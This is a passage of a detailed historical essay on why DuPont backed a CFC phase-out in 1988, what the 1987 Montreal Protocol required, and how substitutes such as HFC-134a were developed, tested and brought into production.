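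The threat continued during the negotiations, as senators introduced bills on CFCs in 1987. That May, one of them, John Chafee, asked the American negotiator Richard Benedick whether his bills had helped to get a strong treaty, and Benedick said they had, according to Haas. Thomas had earlier called for a 95% reduction in production. When he instead proposed rules that followed the treaty's 50% cut, the Alliance praised him for staying close to the international agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

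In March 1988 Congress was again considering bills that went beyond the treaty, and Baucus had scheduled hearings for the week after DuPont's announcement. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to bring stricter rules soon. But fear of American law does not explain why DuPont called on other producers and governments to end CFC production everywhere, when it could have joined the Alliance in defending the treaty against tougher national bills. According to Falkner, DuPont saw a stronger treaty coming and hoped that early support would give it more influence over the pace.

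### Profits and patents

Maxwell and Briscoe make the fullest case that DuPont acted for profit. They argue that its managers saw that international regulation could turn a mature, marginal business into a more lucrative one. A cap on production would make customers in growing markets doubt their future supply and look for alternatives, which DuPont expected to be ahead in selling.

Remarks by the head of the Freon division support this. In 1988 he spoke of "a billion-pound market" (by weight) for alternatives, according to Dialogue Earth. The Greenpeace paper quotes him as saying that the coming restrictions on CFCs created "a tremendous market potential". But both remarks seem to date from after the treaty, so they are weak evidence of what managers thought in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials but cite no company document from 1986 that states the commercial motive.

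DuPont's conduct before March 1988 also fits this argument poorly. A company that mainly wanted to sell substitutes should have asked for deep cuts as soon as it could supply them. DuPont asked only for a limit on growth, followed by a slow transition. A limit would have helped it in a simpler way, by making CFCs scarcer and more expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe note that outsiders might have suspected this, and Congress later taxed CFCs to capture some of the windfall. The hope of selling substitutes probably made both decisions easier to accept, and it mattered more in 1988, when the treaty had made that market much more certain.

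A related story holds that DuPont wanted CFCs banned because its patents were expiring. Andersen and colleagues trace an extreme version to people who rejected the science, some of whom claimed that chemical companies had contrived the idea of ozone depletion to sell HFCs. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, made a milder point in 1990, saying that industry had supported the treaty because CFCs were no longer under patent and companies could now market more profitable compounds.

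DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision, and the dates support them. The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so their expiry cannot explain a policy change some forty years later. It does help explain why CFCs earned so little, which is the part of Tolba's remark that is correct. The claim of a plot also fails because DuPont spent the twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper resisting further regulation.

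In the same position paper, issued on 1 September, Greenpeace (1997) more broadly accused DuPont of denying the problem, delaying regulation, dominating the market for replacements and dumping old technology on poorer countries. There is good evidence for the delay, including Heckert's refusal of 4 March 1988. But Greenpeace also claimed that DuPont's strategy had always been to control the replacement market once regulation came, which is difficult to reconcile with the company's decision to abandon its research around 1981. A company with such a plan would have had good reason to keep a small research programme going even when no regulation was in sight.

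### Reputation and the credit for going first

The senators' letter reminded people of DuPont's public pledge. The Los Angeles Times reported that the letter was generally seen as an embarrassment to a company that prided itself on its environmental reputation. DuPont denied that the letter had affected its decision. But when its officials visited several senators on 24 March to describe the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

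Heckert at first refused the three senators' request, so their letter alone did not change DuPont's position. But his written reply said the company stood by its pledge and was waiting for evidence, which made the refusal harder to maintain when the panel reported soon afterward.

DuPont's concern for its reputation best explains how it made the announcement. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, warned his colleagues that other producers would withdraw from CFCs first if DuPont did not act. He wanted the company to get the largest share of the public credit. DuPont therefore acted quickly and alone, whereas in 1986 it had waited for the Alliance.

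Environmental groups applauded DuPont's change of position, and in 1990 the EPA gave the company an award for protecting the ozone layer, as the journalist Eugene Linden notes. But Multinational Monitor (1991) pointed out that DuPont and its subsidiaries had reported discharging more than 348 million pounds of pollutants in 1989, which made DuPont the largest corporate polluter in the United States. CFCs brought in 2% of DuPont's revenue, so giving them up was a fairly cheap way for a company with that record to improve its standing.

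### How rivals and customers responded

European producers distrusted DuPont's announcement in 1986. They feared that the company had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted regulation so that it could exploit its lead. In early 1987 they reluctantly accepted the idea of a limit, but only one that let output keep growing for a time. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Andersen and colleagues describe Britain's ICI as sceptical and obstructive even after the signing.

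DuPont's 1988 announcement surprised competitors less than it surprised the public. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. By August 1988, two other American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had also announced that they would leave the business.

For comparison, Germany's largest CFC producer, Hoechst, backed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, and pledged to stop production by 1999. In April 1989 it moved the date to 1995, and Solvay, the only other German producer, adopted the same target. Hoechst stopped production in 1994, before any other chemical company.

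Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover. The company was also moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones, and its managers did not want more bad publicity over a product that earned so little. DuPont was in much the same position. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that a large, diversified company gives up a harmful product more readily when it earns little from the product and hopes to sell a replacement.

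DuPont's customers had more to worry about than DuPont did. They owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs for servicing, and DuPont, their political ally for more than a decade, had announced the end of supply without involving them. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American manufacturers made in 1987 used CFCs, and the manufacturers had planned to meet a new energy-efficiency law with better CFC-based insulation. Car makers said they could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out but worried about the owners of older cars.

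The EPA was more hopeful. Thomas called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be available in the near future. DuPont had not yet shown that HFC-134a was safe, so his confidence rested largely on the belief that the world's leading producer would not give up CFCs unless it expected to replace them. Falkner argues that the decision split the industry and made it politically possible for governments to consider ending CFC production.

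### What DuPont continued to resist

DuPont's support for regulation was limited throughout. The EPA and environmental groups asked for a complete phase-out within ten years, but the company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It accepted the treaty's 50% cut partly because the alternative looked like a stricter American law.

After 1988 the main dispute moved to HCFCs, which DuPont planned to use to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, Bedsole told Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon serve every current use. The company argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes, so customers might keep using CFCs for longer and more chlorine would reach the atmosphere.

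This argument had some force, since HCFCs destroy far less ozone than CFCs and some equipment had no other replacement ready. But DuPont was about to sell HCFCs, so it also stood to benefit from the argument. In 1986 Glas had said that substitutes needed incentives from regulators, and four years later DuPont was asking regulators not to restrict some of those substitutes. Congress nevertheless adopted limits on HCFCs in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs, while still defending others such as HCFC-123, which has less than 2% of the ozone-depletion potential of CFC-12.

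In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to bring forward the end date for CFCs, and that October the company moved its own deadline to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). New measurements had shown that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. DuPont had also begun selling the replacement, HFC-134a, and its customers could put off buying it as long as CFCs stayed on the market.

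## September 1987: what the treaty required and what was known about substitutes

The treaty that DuPont accepted in September 1987 limited how much CFC each country could make and use, and lowered those limits in stages, with the last reduction due almost eleven years later. It did not ban CFCs or specify which products had to stop using them. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed the full text as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

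### The limits and their dates

The treaty covered eight substances in two groups. Group I consisted of CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, CFC-114 and CFC-115. Group II consisted of three halons, bromine-containing relatives of CFCs used to put out fires. Halons destroy far more ozone per kilogram than CFCs do. The treaty gives halon-1211 an ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of 3 and halon-1301 an ODP of 10. The treaty did not cover HCFCs.

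| Limit, relative to 1986 | Most countries | Developing countries with low use |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs frozen | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Halons frozen | About January 1992 | About January 2002 |
| CFCs cut by 20% | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| CFCs cut by 50%, unless the parties voted otherwise | July 1998 | July 2008 |

A developing country qualified for the ten-year delay if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. It could increase its use during the delay as long as it stayed below that level. Its later cuts would be measured from its average use in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower, instead of from its 1986 use. For comparison, figures in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the study behind the American rules implementing the treaty, put American use of the three main CFCs at about 1.2 kilograms per person in the mid-1980s.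 Richer countries promised to help poorer ones obtain alternatives, but the treaty named no sum and set up no fund.

The limits applied separately to production and to consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. A producing country could exceed its production limit by 10% of its 1986 output, or 15% after 1998, to supply developing countries or to take over output from plants that closed elsewhere. Members of the European Community could meet the consumption limits jointly.

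The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption had ratified it by then. This protected early signers, because their industries would face no treaty limits until most of the world market did too. The threshold was within reach because the signatories included nearly all the developed countries, which, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), made the vast majority of the world's CFCs. Britain and several other European countries ratified on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the deadline.

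### One limit for five CFCs

The treaty set a single limit on the total of the Group I CFCs, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, and let each country decide which of them to cut.

Suppose a country used 100 kilotonnes of CFC-12, with an ODP of 1.0, and 50 kilotonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8, in 1986. Its weighted total was

100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140

The limit was therefore 140 weighted kilotonnes from 1989, 112 from 1993 and 70 from 1998. The country could meet the 1993 limit without cutting CFC-12 by using 35 kilotonnes less CFC-113, which saves 28 weighted kilotonnes. To meet the 1998 limit, it could stop using CFC-113, which saves 40 weighted kilotonnes, and use 30 kilotonnes less CFC-12. That would leave 70 kilotonnes of CFC-12 for refrigerators and other uses that were hard to change.

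This flexibility mattered because the easy and difficult uses differed so much in size. Aerosols and CFC-113 together made up about 41% of the weighted world total in 1986, according to AFEAS and UNFCCC figures. Ending those two uses would, in principle, have achieved most of a 50% cut from 1986 levels without any change to refrigerators.

Countries had very different starting points, however. The 1978 ban had cut aerosols to about 5% of American CFC-11 and CFC-12 production by the mid-1980s. European countries could still make much of that easy reduction. Japan used about 0.43 kilograms of CFC-113 a person, compared with 0.12 in the European Community, so a separate limit on each CFC would have put much more pressure on its electronics industry.

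The weighted total counted any chemical not on the treaty's list as zero, even if it destroyed some ozone. A foam maker who replaced CFC-12 with HCFC-22 therefore got full credit, although HCFC-22 has about a twentieth of CFC-12's effect on ozone. EPA's suggested options for CFC-113 users even included methyl chloroform, a solvent that was not on the treaty's list but that the agency knew was adding chlorine to the stratosphere.

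Countries could not offset extra halons by cutting CFCs, because the two groups had separate totals. The halon limit was only a freeze, and it started later than the CFC limits. EPA found few ways to reduce halon use at the time.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country that refused to join could have kept making CFCs cheaply and sold them, or products that contained them, to countries that were phasing them out. The treaty tried to prevent this in several stages:

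- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
- Within three years, they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of these as well, although a party could object to the list.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them. A circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 is an example.

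The treaty also made exports to non-parties less attractive. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract these exports when calculating its consumption, so a tonne sold to a non-party counted as a tonne used at home. From the same date, developing countries that had joined could not export to non-parties at all. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology and to stop subsidising new CFC plants in non-parties. A non-party could avoid the import bans if the parties found that it was observing the limits and it had supplied the data.

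These rules gave countries a reason to join and made investment in substitutes safer. A firm that spent heavily on a replacement for CFC-12 had less reason to fear that a competitor in a country outside the treaty would undercut it with the old chemical. The treaty was much less detailed about parties that broke the rules, and left the parties to work out penalties and procedures at their first meeting.

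### How the parties could change the schedule

Governments expected to learn more about both the ozone layer and substitutes, so they agreed to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The panels could report that substitutes were arriving faster than expected or had failed.

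The parties could then use an adjustment to tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty or correct their ODPs. They had to seek consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could adopt the adjustment, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The adjustment would bind every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after formal notification. Adding a new substance required an amendment, which governments would have to ratify.

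Under its own voting rule, the 50% cut would go ahead in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore block a cancellation even if every other party voted for it. The United States alone accounted for roughly a third of world CFC emissions in the late 1970s, so it would have needed few allies to do so.

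This rule made the 50% cut more credible to industry. If the cut had needed a new vote of approval, a chemical company might have waited for the result before building a plant. Under the rule that governments adopted, the cut would go ahead unless a very large majority voted to cancel it, so waiting was riskier.

### What the negotiators wanted

That voting rule was one of the main disputes in the negotiations, which opened in December 1986. The American position was among the most ambitious. A White House memo of May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330 – Stratospheric Ozone* (2024), lists the delegation's aims as a near-term freeze followed by scheduled cuts of perhaps 95%. CFCs would remain only in limited uses "for which no substitutes are commercially available". For one session, the State Department also asked its delegates to press for the inclusion of halons and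 for a meaningful cut beyond a freeze.

The European Community preferred to limit production capacity. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's history of the talks, reports that the Community followed its industry's position and reflected the views of Britain, France and Italy. Community members had already agreed not to build more capacity, so the proposal would have changed little. Output could still have grown until the existing plants were full.

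Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the European Community had been the main opponent of controls. He recalled that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union said alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. His summary may be harsher than what they said in the negotiations, since they were his opponents. Even so, the claim would have been reasonable for car air conditioners, though not for aerosols.

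By February 1987 countries had agreed at least to freeze CFC use near current levels. The draft from the April session in Geneva added a 20% cut and a possible further cut of 30%. Countries then argued about how firm the further cut should be.

Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the American government was divided. One option officials considered was to try to remove the further 30% cut. According to an American options paper in the Archive, the European Community and Japan wanted the cut to require approval by majority vote. Canada, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand wanted it to be "semi-automatic", and the Soviet Union was leaning that way.

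Domestic pressure for cuts made this option risky. According to another memo in the National Security Archive, the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Members of Congress had also introduced bills for unilateral cuts of up to 95%. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA over its abandoned 1980 proposal, and the resulting settlement set deadlines for deciding on new rules. A weak treaty might therefore have led to the unilateral American limits that DuPont feared.

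The text was still unsettled two months before the signing. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, includes a freeze, a 20% cut and a 50% cut, but leaves open whether the 50% cut would come after eight or ten years and whether the treaty would cover halons. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had inserted the figures himself after informal talks in Brussels. In Montreal, Benedick spent most of his time in a back room bargaining over the percentage and the year, according to his deputy's oral history at ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Meanwhile, the deputy negotiated the article that would contain those numbers.

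The last round of negotiations opened the delay to more developing countries. The July draft had offered it only to those using less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms a person. The last round also made the 50% cut harder to cancel, which the draft would have allowed with the support of countries representing only half of world consumption.

Governments also dropped an exception for uses without substitutes. The July draft, much like the American instructions, said that later cuts should aim to eliminate the chemicals "except for uses for which no substitutes are commercially available". The signed article on limits has no such exception, so the dated cuts did not depend on proof that substitutes were on the market. The preamble names elimination as the ultimate goal, taking technical and economic considerations into account, but sets no date for it.

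### What existing technology could deliver

EPA had been studying this question during the talks. Its consultants divided CFC and halon use into 81 applications and estimated the cost of more than 600 ways to reduce it. EPA's Eileen Claussen wrote in draft testimony for a May 1987 Senate hearing that existing technology might reduce use by up to 30% at low cost within about three years. She estimated that a 30% cut in CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have a cumulative cost of around $700 million by 2000, and warned that the figures might change. The draft is in the same Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder.

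These savings required no new chemicals. Food companies could use paper packaging instead of CFC-blown foam. Electronics makers could capture and recycle more of their CFC-113, and service firms could recycle the CFC-11 from large building chillers instead of venting it. Car makers could test air conditioners for leaks just as well with other gases as with CFC-12. Further savings would become possible after three years, as companies replaced old equipment.

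EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany to consider the harder uses. The panel met in February and April 1987 and concluded that new chemicals were slow to reach the market because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were cheap. It expected the new chemicals to be on sale within six years if regulation raised the price of CFCs enough. It also thought that only worldwide rules would give companies enough reason to develop them.

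The panel said that technical and environmental barriers were not the cause of the delay, but the evidence did not justify that much confidence. Claussen concluded that HFC-134a could be available in five or six years "if toxicity problems are not encountered", and toxicologists had not finished testing it. The panel's industry members probably knew more than anyone else about how long development would take, but some of their employers hoped to sell the new chemicals.

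Car and refrigerator makers told the panel that they would accept a substitute refrigerant costing several times as much as CFC-12 if it required few changes to their equipment, but makers of rigid foam insulation said they could not absorb a large price rise. DuPont expected HCFC-123, a possible replacement for the CFC-11 used in foam, to cost $1.25 to $2.50 a pound, compared with 60 cents for CFC-11.

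EPA gave a fuller breakdown in its August 1988 study. The table lists the cuts EPA projected in one scenario for the main American industries, compared with what each would have used without the treaty.

| Use | 1989 | 1993 | 1998 | Main alternatives and when EPA expected them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging foam | 64% | 89% | 92% | HCFC-22 and other packaging, 1988 |
| Solvents | 49% | 62% | 64% | Water-based and plant-based cleaners, 1988 |
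| Remaining aerosols | 40% | 50% | 50% | Carbon dioxide and HCFC-22 blends, 1988 |
| Insulating foam | 7% | 78% | 96% | HCFC-141b, 1991; HCFC-123, 1992 |
| Refrigeration | 8% | 23% | 53% | Recovery during servicing, 1988; HFC-134a, 1992 |
| Car air conditioning | 2% | 9% | 62% | Recovery in large workshops, 1989; HFC-134a, 1992 |

EPA used this scenario, which assumed that companies would be slow to change, as a reference case and did not consider it the most likely outcome. The study also came out eleven months after the signing, when electronics and food-packaging companies had already announced plans to give up CFCs, so it makes some alternatives look readier than they were at the signing. Even so, the difference between the industries is clear. Packaging, cleaning and aerosols could make large cuts in 1989, while car air conditioning and refrigeration had no drop-in substitute and would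 mostly have to wait for HFC-134a.

### How far the targets ran ahead

Because demand for CFCs was growing, the cuts were deeper relative to projected demand than their stated percentages. EPA's draft testimony assumed that demand would grow 2.5% a year without controls. At that rate, the freeze would hold use about 7% below demand in 1989, the 20% cut would hold it 33% below in 1993, and the 50% cut would hold it 63% below in 1998.

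Conservation and existing alternatives could easily have met the freeze, but the 1993 limit was close to the most they could achieve. EPA's estimate of a 30% saving falls just short of 33%, but the agency expected more savings after the first three years even without new chemicals. Its 1988 scenario has insulation makers using HCFCs by 1993, which suggests that new chemicals would make the 20% cut easier, but not that the cut was impossible without them.

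The 50% cut would have been hard to meet with proven technology alone. Even if the world had stopped using CFCs in aerosols and cleaning, demand in 1998 would still have been well over the limit, and the rest of the reduction would have had to come mainly from foam and refrigeration. The most promising replacements there were HCFC-123, HCFC-141b and HFC-134a, which nobody was yet selling as CFC substitutes.

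Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, agrees that alternatives were not readily available but stresses that they were close to implementation. He argues that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only once it was fairly clear that it had profitable alternatives on the way. This fits DuPont better than the French producer Atochem, which opposed the treaty to the end. It is fair to say that the chemistry was close to ready, but the safety testing was not, and it could still have ruled out the leading candidates.

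The treaty limited the consequences if the candidate substitutes failed, because it still allowed half of 1986 production in 1998, about 465,000 weighted tonnes worldwide. Refrigeration and air conditioning would have needed about 300,000 tonnes if they had kept using CFCs and grown by 2.5% a year. If all other uses except foam had stopped, the remainder would have met about half of foam makers' demand. Those reductions would have been expensive, and harder for the United States, which had few aerosols left to cut. But working refrigerators could have stayed in use, and the parties could still have voted to cancel the cut to half of 1986 production.

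The required cuts were also modest compared with the cut of about 85% that EPA considered necessary just to stop CFC-11 and CFC-12 from building up in the atmosphere. Governments could have justified a much steeper schedule on scientific grounds, but they would have had to rely far more on untested substitutes.

The schedule left time to test the new chemicals for safety. The expert panel expected them to be on sale by about 1993, five years before the 50% cut. DuPont expected the safety tests on HFC-134a to take at least five years, so the parties could hope to have the results in time to build factories or change the target.

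## 1987 to 1996: how the substitutes were developed, and how fast

HFC-134a, the chemical that car makers and most refrigerator makers were waiting for, went into production in October 1990, more than two years earlier than the chemical trade press had forecast in 1988. Other substitutes still reached the market first. By 1993, when manufacturers could first buy HFC-134a in large quantities, European aerosol makers had mostly stopped using CFCs and world use of CFC-113 had fallen by more than half. Aerosol and electronics makers moved faster largely because they did not need a new chemical from DuPont or its rivals.

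### Making HFC-134a

Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015) explain in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* that HFC-134a was the favourite because its thermal properties were close to those of CFC-12, it did not burn, and its toxicity appeared to be low. But by 1987 toxicologists had run only short-term tests, and companies would not apply for American approval for several more years.

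Britain's ICI had about a tenth of the world CFC market. Araujo and Harrison, in *Technological Trajectories and Path Dependence*, describe its programme using 1996 interviews with three of its managers. ICI's early history was much like DuPont's. It began looking for alternatives in 1974–75 and had settled on HFC-134a and HCFC-123 by 1980. It then stopped because customers showed little interest and the next step was expensive toxicity testing. ICI reopened the research in March 1986, when its managers expected some regulation of CFCs but not a ban.

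In early 1988 ICI learned that American car makers wanted a replacement for CFC-12 by 1992 and were fairly confident that it should be HFC-134a. ICI's sales director recalled that customers were asking for large quantities of a product that "currently existed in a test tube". The company started building its first plant while its chemists were still developing the technology. Between 1988 and 1993 it invested in three plants, in Britain, the United States and Japan.

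HFC-134a was harder to make than CFC-12, which has only one carbon atom. HFC-134a has two, and three of its four fluorine atoms must end up on the same one. The European Patent Office's *Process for the preparation of 1,1,1,2-tetra-fluoroethane* (1991) describes a route that starts with trichloroethylene, a common degreasing solvent, and has two stages:

1. Trichloroethylene reacts with hydrogen fluoride to form an intermediate: CHCl=CCl₂ + 3HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2HCl
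2. The intermediate reacts with more hydrogen fluoride to form HFC-134a: CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The second stage was difficult because the last chlorine atom is hard to replace. Earlier work on the same starting material had produced mostly the intermediate, with HFC-134a only as a by-product. When both stages were run in one reactor, carbon also built up on the catalyst and quickly made it less active. The inventors first filed for a patent on the two-stage process in Britain in March 1990, about seven months before the first plant opened, so chemists were evidently still improving the method while the factories were being finished.

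DuPont worked on a similar scale. Its researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. The company says it spent $500 million on substitutes over a few years, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) repeats. That is several times the research budgets DuPont announced for 1988 and 1989, so it probably includes the cost of production plants.

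### Testing while building

A toxic substitute would be worthless to every producer, so competitors had good reason to share the cost of testing. In late 1987 and early 1988 they set up two joint programmes. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) studied the new chemicals' health effects. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) studied what would happen to the chemicals in the air and compiled the industry's production figures. Falkner counts thirteen founding members, and seventeen members by the mid-1990s.

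PAFT's toxicologists began with quick, cheap tests that could eliminate a bad candidate early. They exposed rats to high concentrations for a short time and tested cells for genetic damage. They also tested whether the vapour disturbed the heart rhythm of dogs injected with adrenaline to simulate stress, because some people who deliberately inhaled CFC propellants had died of irregular heartbeats. Chemicals that passed could go on to exposures of four and then thirteen weeks, studies of pregnancy, and finally long-term studies of cancer in rats. The toxicologists chose which of these tests to run on each chemical.

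The companies also had to agree on what they were testing. Each had its own manufacturing process, which left its own trace impurities, and none wanted to reveal its process to the others. They therefore gave lists of their likely impurities to an independent accounting firm, which merged them without saying who had supplied what. PAFT's toxicologists then decided how much of each impurity was acceptable, which let the results apply to every producer's product.

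Joint testing saved time as well as money. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that eight producers agreed to share tests on HCFC-141b, a candidate for foam, at a cost of $2–3 million. They expected results in five years instead of six or seven. Meanwhile each company was working on its own manufacturing process, which a DuPont spokesperson admitted was a gamble before the toxicity results were in.

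That gamble explains more of the speed than the sharing does. In July 1990 a British minister told Parliament that PAFT was still testing seven possible substitutes, according to Hansard. ICI opened its HFC-134a plant three months later. If companies had waited for all the results before designing plants, they would have lost several years. HFC-134a later proved to have very low toxicity, but nobody could have been sure of that when construction began.

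Environmental testing also took place while companies were investing in the substitutes. In 1992 Tim Wallington, a chemist at Ford, and three colleagues published a study of a fragment that forms when HFC-134a breaks down in the air. Wallington told The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that investment in the chemical was on the order of a billion dollars. By then factories had been producing HFC-134a for about two years.

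### The forecast and the result

In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A panel the EPA convened that year thought companies would need five to ten years to bring new compounds to market, according to Seidel and colleagues. In February 1989 a British minister was slightly more hopeful, telling Parliament to expect commercial quantities in the early 1990s if the toxicity tests went well (Hansard, 1989).

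In September 1988 DuPont announced that it would start production at Corpus Christi, Texas, in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. Falkner describes a 1989 announcement that set the start at the end of 1990, several months before ICI was due to open its plant. ICI finished three months ahead of schedule. British ministers called its plant at Runcorn, in north-west England, the world's first commercial HFC-134a plant, and the prime minister opened it, according to Hansard (1991). Seidel and colleagues date DuPont's first plant to 1990 as well.

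A newly opened plant, however, may not make enough to supply an industry. The table uses production figures that companies reported to AFEAS, as published on the UNFCCC website. For comparison, the same companies made 424,726 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1987.

| Year | HFC-134a produced, tonnes | Compared with CFC-12 production in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 200 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1991 | 2,200 | 0.5% |
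| 1992 | 6,400 | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 26,500 | 6% |
| 1994 | 50,400 | 12% |
| 1995 | 73,800 | 17% |
| 1996 | 83,700 | 20% |

Production started in 1990, earlier than the experts had forecast, and Seidel and colleagues treat this as proof that the experts had been too cautious. But output was tiny for the first two years and quadrupled in 1993, the year in the original forecast. If "commercial supply" means enough for car and refrigerator factories to change over, the forecast was about right.

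After that, supply grew quickly, and the shortage buyers had feared never happened. Prices fell below ICI's expectations because so many producers opened plants at about the same time.

In 1989 ICI decided not to invest in new HCFCs because its managers assumed governments would soon restrict them, as they had CFCs. It invested in HFCs instead, and in 1992 it built the world's first plant for HFC-32, which it meant to blend with other HFCs to replace HCFC-22. DuPont and Atochem developed both HCFCs and HFCs. Governments did not tighten the limits on HCFCs as fast as ICI expected, and many customers chose HCFCs because they worked in existing equipment. ICI's managers later regarded their choice as a mistake.

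### Oils, compressors and cars

HFC-134a needed different lubricants as well as new factories. A little oil always escapes from a refrigerator's compressor into the pipes. CFC-12 mixes with mineral oil and carries it back to the compressor, but HFC-134a hardly mixes with it, so the oil can collect in the cold part of the circuit until the compressor runs short of lubricant.

Engineers turned to two kinds of synthetic oil, polyol esters and polyalkylene glycols, which do mix with HFC-134a. But both absorb moisture from the air much more readily than mineral oil, and water can damage the oil and the metal parts. Before relying on these oils in a machine that might run for 15 years, manufacturers needed to know whether the mixture of oil and refrigerant would stay stable when hot and in contact with metal.

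In 1992, two years after the first HFC-134a plant opened, engineers were still checking how the refrigerant behaved in equipment. *Chemical and Thermal Stability of Refrigerant-Lubricant Mixtures with Metals* (Huttenlocher, 1992) reports sealed-tube tests of 21 combinations of refrigerant and oil. These included HFC-134a and five other HFCs with several esters and glycols, all dried to no more than 25 parts of water per million, and some HCFCs and CFC-11 with older types of oil. The same year, DuPont was testing HFC-134a with equipment materials at its technical centre in Geneva, according to the German trade magazine *Die Kälte & Klimatechnik* (2000).

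Compressors needed changes too. HFC-134a boils at about −26 °C, compared with −30 °C for CFC-12, so its vapour is at a lower pressure at freezer temperatures. A compressor has to pump a larger volume of it to do the same cooling. Refrigerator makers also had to adjust the capillary tube, a narrow pipe that controls how fast liquid refrigerant enters the cold side.

These changes were easier than finding the chemical, but they took time to reach every factory and repair shop. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, was still running a two-day course on the change in January 1996. Its *HFC-134a Training Workshop for Domestic Refrigeration* (1996) includes sessions on comparing the two refrigerants, handling ester oils, choosing capillary tubes, and good practice in production and servicing.

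Car makers made the most important commitment. Andersen and colleagues report that the car makers jointly announced they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, although regulators had not approved it and nobody was making it commercially. Andersen and colleagues argue that this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. ICI's managers independently gave the car makers' demand as the reason for their crash programme. The jump in production in 1993 suggests that car factories began to change over in large numbers around then, about a year later than the car makers had hoped.

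Existing cars still needed CFC-12, because HFC-134a was not a drop-in substitute. In 1988 CFCs were so cheap that mechanics routinely released what was left in an air conditioner before refilling it, the Los Angeles Times reported. That January the EPA, car makers, repair firms and environmental groups began a project to recycle the refrigerant instead. Within about a year they had equipment that passed independent tests, and the car makers agreed to its use for warranty repairs. The car makers also ordered the equipment in bulk and told their dealers to use it. Andersen and colleagues put equipment sales at more than $2 billion within another year.

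Owners of larger refrigeration systems could make similar savings. UNEP cites a survey in which members of the International Institute of Refrigeration judged that the industry could easily cut its emissions by up to 40% through better maintenance, training and technical standards. Equipment for cleaning and reusing refrigerant already existed, and for large systems it could pay for itself even while CFCs were cheap.

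Yet the refrigeration and air conditioning industry as a whole was slow to change. Falkner reports that its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, including HCFC-22, rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Manufacturers blamed the lack of a drop-in substitute. Falkner thinks their close ties to the chemical companies also mattered, because the manufacturers waited for a new fluid instead of redesigning their machines around something else.

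### Circuit boards without CFC-113

Electronics makers seemed worse off than refrigerator makers at first. In early 1988 chemical companies expected CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, to be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and DuPont's promising substitute for it had just failed toxicity tests. Electronics companies said they could not do without CFC-113 and hoped governments would give them more time.

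The difficulty came from how manufacturers soldered circuit boards. Solder sticks only to clean metal, so they first applied flux to remove the thin layer of oxide. Flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board or let current leak between connections. CFC-113 dissolved the residue, did little damage to plastic parts and evaporated without leaving a film. Companies looked for another liquid with exactly those properties and did not find one, but they could make reliable boards in other ways.

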